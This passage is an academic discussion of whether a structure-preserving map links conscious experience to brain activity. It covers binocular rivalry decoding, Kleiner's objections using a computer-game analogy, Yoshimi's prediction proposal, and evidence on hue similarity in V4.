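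In binocular rivalry, each eye is shown a different image, such as a face, and the viewer is usually aware of only one at a time. Fleming and Shea cite recordings from monkeys in which researchers could decode both faces from the same brain region, but the seen face and the suppressed one occupied different subspaces. The suppressed face could still have the same similarities to other faces within its own subspace. To find out, researchers would have to compare the distances among many suppressed faces with the distances among the same faces when seen.

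Wiese suggests looking for asymmetries that only conscious states have. For example, we experience time as running from past to future, and it may be impossible to experience it in reverse, although a brain could represent a reversed sequence unconsciously. If so, the space of conscious states would lack the representations of reversed sequences that the space of unconscious states contains.

The claim that similar experiences go with similar patterns concerns only patterns that accompany experiences, so shared structure would not refute it. However, shared structure would mean that we could not conclude that an area produces experience just because it has the right structure.

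### What a structure-preserving map explains

Kleiner doubts that researchers should assume a structure-preserving map between experience and the brain. Such a map presupposes that we already know both structures. If we know only the neural distances, we can define the dissimilarity of two experiences as the distance between their neural patterns, and the map then preserves distances whatever the experiences are like. Similarly, for a topology, if we call a set of experiences open whenever the brain states that produce them form an open set, the continuity claim becomes a convention again.

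A structure-preserving map also does not explain why experience has one structure and not another. It pairs points with points, but an explanation would have to show how experience would differ if the brain were different. Kleiner gives the example of a computer game, whose code determines every scene without having the structure of any scene. The calculations of integrated information theory do not preserve structure either, so assuming a structure-preserving map rules out the theory before it is tested.

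These are good reasons not to treat the map as a premise or an explanation, but they are weaker objections to testing for one. Judgements of hue and scans of V4 are separate measurements, so the two tables can disagree, as they did for V1. Wiese also describes a proposal by Jeff Yoshimi that would allow some prediction. If the patterns for female and male faces occupy separate regions of the space of brain states, a shift in activity from one region to the other should change whether the person sees a female or a male face. This still requires knowing beforehand which regions go with which experiences.

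In the computer game, changing a single character of the code may leave the scene as it was or replace it entirely, so similar programs need not produce similar scenes. Colour vision does seem to preserve neighbourhoods, because hues that look alike evoke similar patterns of activity in V4 and VO1, and the patterns for some hues can be used to predict those for others. This comparison is harder to make for emotions and thoughts. Fleming and Shea note that people can judge these to be similar too, but that the judgements may reflect more than how the experiences feel.
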